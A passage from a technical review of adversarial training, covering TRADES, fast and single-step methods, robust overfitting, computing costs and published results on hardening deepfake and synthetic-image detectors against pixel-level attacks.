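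The faint traces that generators leave could well behave like the weak features. That would make the example more relevant to detecting deepfakes than to telling cats from dogs, but it remains an analogy until someone measures whether the traces do behave this way.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off with TRADES

Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training shows the model attacked images with their correct labels. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) separated the two goals instead. They divided robust error into the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack and the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

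min over θ of the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over permitted x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output on the clean image and f(x′) is its output on the attacked one. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term penalises differences between the two outputs, whether or not the model's answer is correct, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The weight of the second term is 1/λ. When it is near zero, training is almost ordinary, and when it is very large, training favours a model that gives every image the same answer.

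Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only six more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another five. On handwritten digits, however, clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2% over the whole range.

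TRADES lets a developer choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy, but it doesn't reliably offer a better one than PGD training. In Hou and Liu's tests, PGD training reached 84.1% clean and 43.1% robust accuracy, while one setting of TRADES scored lower on both, at 81.9% and 41.5%. They also cite earlier work that found comparable trade-offs from adjusting the budget in PGD training.

### The case that the trade-off is avoidable

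Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any one colour value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair from different classes differed by 0.212 of the pixel range, or about 54/255. An attacker who can change each colour value by at most 8/255 can't make those two images identical, even by altering both. In the other three datasets, images of different classes were also more than twice the usual attack limit apart, once the researchers had set aside a handful of duplicate and very noisy images.

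They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are separated in this way. Suppose that every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another, and that the classifier picks the class with the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

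The proof requires the set of all possible images in each class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets, but argue that close pairs must be rare if the datasets contain none. High accuracy and robustness should therefore, they argue, be achievable on the test sets. They also point out that the classes in the example from Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because normal distributions have no outer limit and so the two classes overlap.

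However, separation in a dataset can't show that the trade-off is avoidable, because a finite sample from that example would pass the same test. In the version with 100 weak features and a budget of 0.6, the chance that two points with opposite labels lie within 1.2 of each other, twice the budget, is less than 1 in 10²⁴, because with so many features at least one nearly always differs by more. Even 50,000 points would almost certainly look separated, although no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new points from that distribution.

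Real and generated images may also be less widely separated. Yang and colleagues compared images of different kinds of objects, but a generator can reproduce a particular photograph, and the copy may be much closer to the original than any picture of a dog is to a picture of a cat.

Their training experiments provide better evidence. A network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean images was 99.8% for the training set and 83.5% for the test set, where an ordinary network reached 93.8%. The network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images, so much of the problem lay in generalising to new ones.

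Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalisation, recovered some of the lost accuracy. The best clean accuracy for a robust CIFAR-10 model rose to 86.4%, more than seven points below that of an ordinary network. On photographs of house numbers, one robust method with dropout reached 95.2% clean accuracy, within 1.5 points of the best ordinary network, and 55.2% robust accuracy.

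### Would more data remove the gap?

If poor generalisation causes much of the loss, more training data might reduce it. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting of that result, in which the two classes form clouds of points around opposite centres. A single labelled example can be enough to classify new points accurately, but the number needed for robustness grows with the number of input dimensions. This explains why robust accuracy may be low on a dataset large enough for ordinary training, but it doesn't establish that extra data would restore the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

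Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding correctly labelled altered examples to the training data can make a model less accurate on clean data, even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists.

Their simplest example predicts a number from a weighted sum of two inputs, whose true weights are 1 and 0. The original training data give no information about either weight, so a method that prefers small weights sets both to 0, which is correct for the second. Training then adds an altered example in which both inputs equal 1 and the correct value is 1. The two weights must now sum to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. This improves the estimate of the first weight but worsens the estimate of the second. The average error on clean data rises if the second input has more than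 three times the variance of the first in ordinary data.

Enough data would determine both weights and remove the problem. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they enlarged the training set, and they infer that it could vanish with unlimited data. But Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it once the training set grew. The pattern may depend on the dataset and the budget, and a trend within a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about unlimited data.

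Raghunathan and colleagues also argue that the trade-off is avoidable in principle, because people recognise objects accurately and small changes don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues had already countered that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. The comparison with people is even weaker for deepfakes, because detectors are useful largely for picking up traces that people miss.

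Unlabelled images are a cheaper source of data. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels them, and a second model learns to match those labels on both the clean and the attacked versions. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both over standard adversarial training at every training-set size they tried, though that is easier than matching the clean accuracy of an ordinary model.

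### Recent attempts to narrow the gap

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 each report a method with higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD training in the same experiments. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as clean/robust accuracy. Hou and Liu tested with 20-step PGD, and the other two groups used AutoAttack, which is usually harder to resist. The robust figures are therefore comparable only within a row or between the last two rows.

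| Method | Ordinary training, clean only | PGD training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN (Hou and Liu), fixed setting | 95.1% | 84.1% / 43.1% | 87.4% / 45.2% |
| RAAT (Wang and colleagues) | – | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| SIP-AT (Redgrave and Czajka) | 91.7% | 74.4% / 28.4% | 82.3% / 35.1% |

TCN takes the expected attack budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal features accordingly. Its reported 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% robust accuracy would nearly close the gap, but they require someone to set that input correctly for both the clean images and the ones attacked with a budget of 8/255. If the input is set for clean images but the images are attacked, accuracy is 11.7%. A detector's operator doesn't know which files an attacker has altered, so the realistic figure is the one in the table, where the input is always set to 8/255. That recovers about three of the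 eleven points lost to PGD training.

Wang and colleagues found that weakening the attacks on training images close to the decision boundary improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, so RAAT uses weaker attacks on those images. It also trains the network to give consistent answers on blends of attacked images. RAAT improves both clean accuracy and robustness by around one point. On a larger network, clean accuracy was practically unchanged, at 87.5%.

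Wang and colleagues also compared a stronger version of RAAT with 11 earlier methods on a similar small network. It reached 82.8% clean accuracy and 51.7% robust accuracy, the highest robust accuracy of the 12. Clean accuracy ranged from 78.7% to 85.5%, and the method with the highest clean accuracy had only 37.2% robust accuracy. Even that method's clean accuracy was roughly ten points below the 95% or so that ordinary training gives for a network this size in Hou and Liu's experiments.

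SIP-AT leaves the most important parts of each training image untouched so the network can keep using fragile but informative details there. Its eight-point gain in clean accuracy, seemingly the largest of the three, was measured against unusually weak PGD training. Wang and colleagues got 82.9% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy from PGD training with the same architecture, dataset and attack, both higher than SIP-AT's results. On a larger network, SIP-AT raised clean accuracy from 83.9% to 86.1% but cut robust accuracy from 45.5% to 36.5%.

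A fourth method, ARAFT, starts from a pretrained backbone, as many recent deepfake detectors do. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) present it in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* for systems that identify where a photograph was taken by finding the best match in a database. ARAFT fine-tunes such a system on attacked images while keeping its features close to those the original system computed for the clean images.

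The experiments with ARAFT allowed a loss of at most five points in clean accuracy on the validation data, a limit set in advance. Within that limit, ARAFT raised the share of attacked photographs matched to the right place from zero to 47.3% for one system and 55.3% for another, averaged over attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. Plain adversarial training produced no usable model within the limit. On the test data, ARAFT was as robust as plain adversarial training to attacks at 2/255 and kept about ten more points of clean accuracy, but it was six to nine points less robust at 4/255.

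On two test sets that differed strongly from the training data, ARAFT lost up to 24 points of clean accuracy, so the five-point limit did not hold there. Each new generator exposes a deepfake detector to the same kind of change. A developer who measures the accuracy loss from adversarial training only on familiar generators may therefore badly underestimate it.

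## What does adversarial training cost in computing, data and coverage?

Adversarial training against a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. Faster methods take two or three times as much, but they usually lose some robustness and fail completely on some datasets. Adversarial training also needs far more data, and it protects mainly against the kind of input change used in training. Most of these measurements, like those of clean accuracy, come from object classifiers rather than deepfake detectors.

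### Counting passes through the network

Ordinary training runs each batch of images forward through the network to compute the loss and backward to compute the gradient, then updates the weights. Adversarial training with a PGD attack adds another forward and backward pass for every step of the attack, because the gradient changes as the image changes. An attack with K steps therefore requires K + 1 pairs of passes per batch, including the pair for the weight update, or 11 pairs for a ten-step attack. A detector that normally trains in a day would take about 11 days.

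The exact multiple depends on how the computation is counted. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts ten-step adversarial training at nine times the computation of ordinary training. If each attack step took as much work as an ordinary training step, ten steps and an update would take 11 times as much. A lower figure is plausible because an attack step needs only the gradient for the image. Skipping the gradients for the weights saves about a third of the work in each attack step, which would bring the total to about 7.7 times. TRADES, the method Bartoldson and colleagues used, takes more than that because it also processes the clean images.

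Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, timed real training runs of a large network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.0 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 90.3 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| "Free", 2 repeats | 13.6 | 91.5% | 33.9% |
| "Free", 8 repeats | 13.1 | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| "Free", 10 repeats | 13.1 | 83.9% | 46.3% |

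Seven-step training took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training, slightly less than the eight times expected from the simple count. The images were tiny, and the total computation rises quickly with image size. Shafahi and colleagues mention an earlier ImageNet model that another group trained against 30-step attacks, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training and ran on 128 graphics processors.

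The increase in computation can be much larger for a detector with a frozen backbone. Ordinarily, the developer can run each image through the backbone once, store the features and train the small classifier on them. Adversarial training makes stored features useless because the attack keeps changing the images. Ten rounds through the dataset with a ten-step attack require 110 forward passes and 100 backward passes through the backbone for each image.

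### "Free" training

The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. Free training uses both gradients at once, updating the weights and moving the image by the full budget in the harmful direction. One such move makes a weak attack, so the program trains on the same batch several times in a row, building up the change from one repeat to the next. With eight repeats, it makes an eighth as many rounds through the dataset, so the total computation stays the same.

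In the table, clean accuracy falls from 91.5% with two repeats to 83.9% with ten, and robust accuracy stops improving after eight. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, free training reached 31.8% robust accuracy in 50 hours, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% in 174 hours. Free training with a larger network closed most of that accuracy gap and still took less time than two-step training.

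A more recent comparison is less favourable to free training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared about 20 training methods using the same network, schedule and data. On CIFAR-10, free training took 33 minutes and reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while PGD training took 117 minutes and reached 50.5%.

### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training needs only two forward-backward passes per update, but for years researchers thought it was useless against PGD attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter made it work in *Fast is better than free* (2020) by starting each attack from a random point within the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, their single-step training took 12 minutes and gave 46.1% robust accuracy, while seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and gave 50.7%.

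In their best-known result, Wong and colleagues used a single-step attack to train a network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, where the original PGD training had taken 80 hours. Most of that saving came from a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer rounds of training. With the same changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the single-step attack made training less than three times as fast.

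Single-step training can also fail suddenly. When Wong and colleagues removed the random start, the network had 85.2% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy against PGD. Increasing the step from 10/255 to 16/255 had the same effect. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training just before the collapse gave about 40% robust accuracy but only 71% clean accuracy.

Teymourian and colleagues trace the failure to attacks that always move the image by the same amount. The network learns to classify the points where those attacks land but leaves weak spots between them. One collapsed network, trained at 8/255, did well against FGSM changes of 6/255 but badly against changes of 2/255. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, a network trained with plain FGSM had 80.8% accuracy on FGSM images but only 36.5% on clean images and 0.4% under AutoAttack, so testing it only with FGSM would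 have hidden the failure.

Their remedy, SORA, adjusts the size of the step during training. Let g be the image gradient at the random starting point, p the signs of its entries, and g′ the image gradient at the attacked point, which the program can get from the weight update at no real cost. SORA computes

r = (p · g′) / (sum of the absolute values in g)

If the gradient has not changed between the two points, r equals 1. A lower value usually means that the loss curves along the way and that a long step may overshoot. The next batch gets a maximum step of 0.02/(1 − r), capped at 16/255, and each colour value gets a random step between zero and that maximum. At r = 0.9 the cap applies, at r = 0.5 the maximum is about 10/255, and at r = 0 it is about 5/255. (In practice, SORA uses a running average of r.)

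The table compares SORA, which needs two pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, with ten-step PGD, which needs eleven. The network type is the same for all four datasets, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | SORA, clean | SORA, robust | PGD, clean | PGD, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9% | 43.8% | 79.4% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.7% | 21.6% | 53.6% | 22.9% |
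| TissueMNIST | 58.9% | 47.1% | 57.8% | 48.6% |
| PathMNIST | 84.9% | 35.5% | 77.6% | 50.7% |

SORA lost one to three points of robustness on three of the datasets but 15 on PathMNIST. Two-step PGD, which needs only one more pair of passes than SORA, reached 40.8% on PathMNIST. Another single-step method, N-FGSM, matched SORA on CIFAR-10 but fell to 1.9% on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the difficulty of PathMNIST to fine textures and to classes that lie close together. Distinguishing real from generated images probably involves both, so success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a method that needs little computation would work for a deepfake detector.

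Pan and Yao report smaller losses, but only on standard object datasets. LIET, the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 by PGD accuracy, reached 50.0% under AutoAttack after 43 minutes of training. PGD training took 117 minutes and did only slightly better. On CIFAR-100, LIET's robustness was within 0.3 points of PGD training's, but its clean accuracy was seven points lower. LIET is Pan and Yao's own earlier method, although they published the code for the whole comparison. Some other methods were unreliable. ELLE, for example, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. Repeating failed runs would use up some of the time saved.

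### Updating only some of the weights

Another way to reduce the resources adversarial training needs is to start from a pretrained network and change only a few of its weights. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) ran one round of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients. They then trained only those weights, about 4% of the 85 million in a vision transformer.

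On CIFAR-10, this method had 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 41.2% when all the weights were trainable, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. It reduced peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, but training took about as long (4.84 hours against 4.86) because the program still has to compute every gradient. LoRA, a popular method that adds small trainable modules to a frozen network, was slower at 7.1 hours and less robust at 38.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LoRA reached only 4.9%, a third of what full training achieved. Training few weights therefore makes large backbones easier to fit in memory, but it doesn't remove the computation that the attacks require.

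### Why more training can make a model less robust

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks can become less robust as training continues, whereas ordinary networks usually keep improving or at least do not get worse. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at round 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The loss on attacked training images kept falling, so the network was fitting those images more closely without getting better at new ones.

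This gradual decline, called robust overfitting, also affects multi-step training, unlike the sudden collapse seen in single-step methods. The simplest remedy is to test the network against attacks during training and keep the best version. Plain PGD training, stopped early, reached 56.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Much of the apparent progress from newer methods therefore came from stopping at a good time. Rice and colleagues' peak figures are slightly inflated, though, because they chose the best version using the test set.

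The only other standard remedy for overfitting that clearly beat early stopping used additional unlabelled images, which suggests that a shortage of data is part of the problem.

### How far more data and larger models can go

Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained models on synthetic images from diffusion models and similar generators. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but their best model used 300 million synthetic ones and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three percentage points above the previous record.

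To predict the effect of going further, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. Both B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. According to a separate fit, the best way to use ten times as much computing with high-quality images was to make the network about 3.6 times as large and train it on about 2.7 times as many images.

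The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also score about 90% on these attacked images, and that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors of 2024. That is up to a billion times the computing used in their best run, so the estimate is a long extrapolation. It also assumes current methods, and better algorithms or network designs could change it.

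The human limit comes from attacks that alter some of these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fits. This does not apply to deepfakes, because a fake remains a fake whatever noise an attacker adds. But synthetic data is less useful for detectors, because developers can generate as many fakes as they need but cannot generate examples of real photographs. Pan and Yao also warn that very large synthetic datasets may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores.

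*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's size. However, its attacks were random noise, masks, inserted objects and common corruptions, none of which uses the model's gradients. The pretrained vision transformer that Wang, Ding and Wang started from had 85 million weights and 0% accuracy against PGD, so size alone does not protect a model from an attacker who can compute gradients.

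### Changes outside the training budget

Robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to another, and can conflict with it. In the earlier example from Tsipras and colleagues, small changes to every feature defeat a classifier that averages the 100 weak features but not one that uses only the strong feature.

Suppose the attacker may instead change only one feature, but by up to 2. Flipping the strong feature between 1 and −1 always defeats the classifier that relies on it. Changing one weak feature moves the average by only 0.02, so the averaging classifier's accuracy drops from 99.9% to 99.7%. Training against small changes to every feature favours the strong feature and so leaves the classifier vulnerable to one large change. In pictures, the small changes correspond to faint noise everywhere, and the large change to a heavy edit of a small area.

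Developers can train against several kinds of attack together, as Maini et al. and Tramèr and Boneh did in 2019. This takes more computation, since two ten-step attacks on every batch need 20 pairs of forward and backward passes before the weight update. Developers also need to know which kinds of attack to expect.

Robustness also weakens when the images change. In experiments by Wang, Ding and Wang, the fully fine-tuned transformer had 43.6% accuracy against 20-step PGD on the CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy under attack fell to 25.1% on a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, and to 25.2% on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Without an attack, its accuracy on the corrupted images was 69.6%, compared with 77.0% for the network before adversarial training. Corruption reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 15 points instead of 19, but its accuracy on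 clean images was already lower.

### Uneven protection across classes

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes, and in the extreme case the network gives every image the same answer. That seems to have happened when Teymourian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES on PathMNIST. Its accuracy was 18.64% both on clean images and under every attack, which is the score a network gets by assigning every image to the most common class. A slightly different network trained with TRADES on the same data reached 75.3% clean and 48.3% robust accuracy. Another method, AAER, ended at 18.64% in six of the ten settings they tried.

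The low score on PathMNIST reveals the failure, but a detector's score might not. On a test set with RAID's ratio of four fakes to every real image, a detector that called everything fake would score 80% on both clean and robust accuracy. Developers therefore need separate results for real images and fakes, as with recall degradation.

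## Does adversarial training work on deepfake detectors?

Adversarial training has made some face-swap and speech detectors harder to fool, but it failed almost completely in the broadest test on detectors of fully synthetic images. The strongest results come from experiments that never ran a new attack on the retrained detector. When researchers did attack the retrained detectors, those for face swaps and speech kept part of their protection and usually made more errors on ordinary files.

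### Collapse on fully synthetic images

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, tried adversarial training on four detectors. They used PGD training, TRADES, and RAT, a variant that also adds random noise to the network's weights. The detectors were CNN-F (CNNSpot in the paper), UnivCLIP (UnivFD in the paper), FreqNet, which looks for high-frequency patterns, and NPR, which looks at how neighbouring pixels relate.

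The table shows the accuracy of detectors trained on photographs and ProGAN fakes. For each kind of adversarial training, it lists accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under a PGD attack. The training and the attack both use a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | Ordinary training, clean only | PGD training | TRADES | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-F | 99.9% | 50.6% / 49.9% | 50.1% / 6.5% | 50.2% / 0.9% |
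| UnivCLIP | 98.8% | 69.6% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 0.0% | 98.3% / 0.2% |
| FreqNet | 95.8% | 57.8% / 45.3% | 50.6% / 8.4% | 50.7% / 0.5% |
| NPR | 95.7% | 51.5% / 51.5% | 51.5% / 16.2% | 50.8% / 0.4% |

PGD training cut CNN-F's clean accuracy from 99.9% to 50.6%, about what a detector would score by giving every image the same answer. An attack can't change a constant answer, so CNN-F's 49.9% accuracy under PGD attack doesn't show robustness.

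After training with TRADES or RAT, CNN-F was right about half the time without an attack and less than 7% of the time with one. Its scores probably all lay close to the threshold, where a tiny change in either direction changes the answer.

After TRADES training, UnivCLIP still classified 95.5% of clean images correctly, but PGD attacks fooled it practically every time. If Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept its backbone frozen, as is usual, adversarial training could adjust only the small classifier on top, and an attacker could change the backbone's features as easily as before. The detector kept 72.3% accuracy under C&W, another well-known attack, so testing with C&W alone would have made the training look successful.

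A backbone that other researchers had already adversarially trained on general images did little better. UnivCLIP with this backbone had 81.0% accuracy on clean images and 3.4% under PGD. However, the PGD attack used a budget of 8/255, at least twice the 2/255 or 4/255 used to train the backbone.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GenImage, a benchmark with fakes from eight generators. On either dataset, no combination of detector and training method exceeded 52.5% accuracy under PGD attack.

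Training on smaller perturbations did not prevent the collapse either. CNN-F reached only 50.8% clean accuracy when its training attacks were limited to 1/255, although the same limit lowered the accuracy of Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 network by just two points. Diao and colleagues had reported a similar collapse in 2024, but three people worked on both papers, so the earlier result is not independent confirmation.

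### Why training can get stuck

During PGD training, the loss stayed around 0.69 (ln 2), the loss a detector gets if it assigns every image a 50% chance of being fake.

The linear detector in the earlier example shows how training can end up there. It gives a fake a score of 2.94, which an attack at 8/255 lowers by 4.72, to −1.78. The loss on the attacked fake is ln(1 + e^1.78), or about 1.94. Halving all the weights halves both the original score and the attack's effect, so the attacked score becomes −0.89 and the loss falls to 1.23. Setting the weights to zero lowers the loss to 0.69. Unless the detector can find stronger evidence elsewhere in the image, training will keep shrinking the weights until the detector ignores the image.

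At a budget of 1/255, the same attack would lower the score by only 0.59, and training would not push the weights to zero. CNN-F collapsed even at 1/255, which suggests that its traces are much fainter than those in the example, or that something else went wrong in training. For example, a deep network might get stuck giving every image the same answer even though a better solution exists. Starting with a tiny budget and raising it gradually could test this, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues report separate runs at fixed budgets.

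They explain the collapse through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the features Z that a detector extracts and the correct labels Y, it is

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the features, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the result ranges from 0, when the features are useless, to ln 2, when they settle the label. If an attack changes the features by ΔZ, the information in the attacked features is approximately

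I(Z + ΔZ; Y) ≈ I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z)

The first term on the right is the information in the clean features. The second is any information the attack's change adds once those features are known.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tracked both terms while adversarially training a ResNet-50, once to detect generated images and once to tell dogs from cats. The second term stayed low in both tasks. The first stayed near zero only in the generated-image task, where the features of real, fake, clean and attacked images became mixed. They conclude that adversarial training destroys the link between features and labels when the task is detecting generated images.

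However, this information estimate mostly restates the stuck loss. The researchers could not compute H(Y | Z) directly, so they used the training loss instead. H(Y) is 0.69, so a loss of 0.69 gives an estimate of zero whatever the cause of the failure. The estimate can also miss information that the features contain but the final classifier doesn't use. The researchers describe a trade-off in which the detector loses information about clean images as it gains information about attacked ones, but their measurements for generated images show almost no information about either.

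The comparison with dogs and cats is more informative because it shows that the method could train a two-class classifier. In a separate experiment with ordinary training, the same attacks moved the features of real and generated images further than the features of dog and cat images. Both findings fit the idea that detectors of synthetic images depend on unusually faint evidence. Because of the failure, Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave up on adversarial training and proposed TRIM, a defence that needs no retraining.

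### Detectors that measure reconstruction error

*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training on two detectors, DIRE and LaRE². Without it, attacks reduce both detectors' accuracy to nearly 0%. DIRE uses the error in a diffusion model's reconstruction of the image. LaRE² measures a similar error in the model's compressed version of the image and gives its classifier both the error and the image.

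The researchers trained with attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and one to eight attack steps, then kept the most robust version. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under a 100-step attack at 8/255.

| Generator | DIRE, clean | DIRE, robust | LaRE², clean | LaRE², robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
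| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

Adversarial training reduced DIRE's clean accuracy and barely improved its robustness. LaRE² did very well on FLUX, but on the other three generators its accuracy under attack was below 50%, worse than guessing.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly an attack disturbs each detector's features. They measure this by

ρ(x) = ‖φ(x_adv) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

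where φ(x) is the reconstruction error of the clean image and φ(x_adv) is that of the attacked one. For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the attack typically changed the error by 90% of its original size. It was lower for LaRE², and within LaRE² the generators with lower values tended to have higher robust accuracy.

But the two detectors were also trained differently. Computing gradients through DIRE's diffusion model takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues calculated each image's reconstruction error once and attacked the stored error during training, using a limit of 0.0089 instead of 8/255. The test attack changed the image itself and exploited the whole reconstruction process, so it could cause changes that were absent from DIRE's training.

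LaRE²'s training was closer to the test because it altered the pixels and recalculated the error after each change, although it still skipped the gradients through the diffusion model. The results therefore show that a less compute-intensive substitute for adversarial training fails on DIRE, but they don't show that full adversarial training would fail.

### A near-perfect result for face-swap detectors

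Experiments by Serrano and colleagues seem to contradict this. They trained five face-swap detectors from scratch on FaceForensics++, a collection of real videos and four kinds of manipulated ones. They used three attacks, PGD, FGSM and FPBA, the last of which targets both pixels and frequency patterns.

Training on all three attacks cut the average attack success rate from 85.7% to 1.1% when the test images came from attacks on the same architecture. AUC on clean images hardly changed, falling from 0.954 with ordinary training to 0.951. It stayed above 0.94 for every reported training mix.

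The attack budgets were too similar to explain the contrast with the collapse: 9/255 for the five face-swap detectors and 8/255 in the collapse. Architecture isn't an obvious explanation either, because the five include Xception, which is a convolutional network like CNN-F. However, all five look for traces of face manipulation rather than signs that the whole picture was generated.

The training and testing procedures differed far more. Only 20% of the training images were attacked, all before training began, so giving every image the same answer would have done little to lower the loss. The test images came from attacks on the original detectors, so the 1.1% does not measure resistance to a new attack.

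The results suggest that the detectors learned to recognise particular noise patterns. An attack success rate of 1.1% means 98.9% accuracy on attacked images, which on a balanced test set implies an AUC of at least 0.978. That is higher than the 0.951 on clean images, so the attack seems to have made the images easier to classify. This could happen because noise made against the old detector pushes fakes towards "real" and real images towards "fake", and a new detector that recognises the direction can infer the correct label from the noise.

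Another sign is that PGD images fooled the detectors trained only on PGD images about 0.1% of the time, but FGSM images with the same budget fooled them 31% of the time. FGSM is the weaker attack, and PGD could have made any change that FGSM makes. A detector that withstood the worst changes within 9/255 would resist both.

Leaving one attack out of training had a similar effect. The omitted attack succeeded 29.7% of the time when it was PGD or FGSM, and 35.7% when it was FPBA. These rates are well below the 71.7% to 99.6% for undefended detectors, so some protection carries over between attacks, but they are about 30 times the headline figure.

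The next table gives success rates, averaged over all three attacks, for other architectures and for Celeb-DF, a second set of face-swap videos not used in training.

| Attacked images in training | FaceForensics++, same architecture | FaceForensics++, other architecture | Celeb-DF, same architecture | Celeb-DF, other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
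| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, made on all five architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Training on attacks against several architectures gave the best protection against images made on a different one. On Celeb-DF, however, most of the training mixes made the detectors slightly easier to fool. Training on all three attacks raised the attack success rate from 53.0% to 59.1%, and only training on FPBA lowered it.

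Many of the errors in the Celeb-DF figures have little to do with attacks, because the undefended detectors' AUC on clean Celeb-DF images was only 0.798. Adversarial training raised that AUC to between 0.817 and 0.829.

Against undefended detectors, PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time on FaceForensics++ but 65.1% on Celeb-DF, even though Serrano and colleagues describe attacking the same trained detectors in both cases. This gap is hard to explain, because an attacker with the weights should succeed nearly every time on any set of images. The way the Celeb-DF images were prepared may have weakened the attacks, so the evidence that adversarial training does harm on that dataset is weak.

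### New attacks on retrained face-swap detectors

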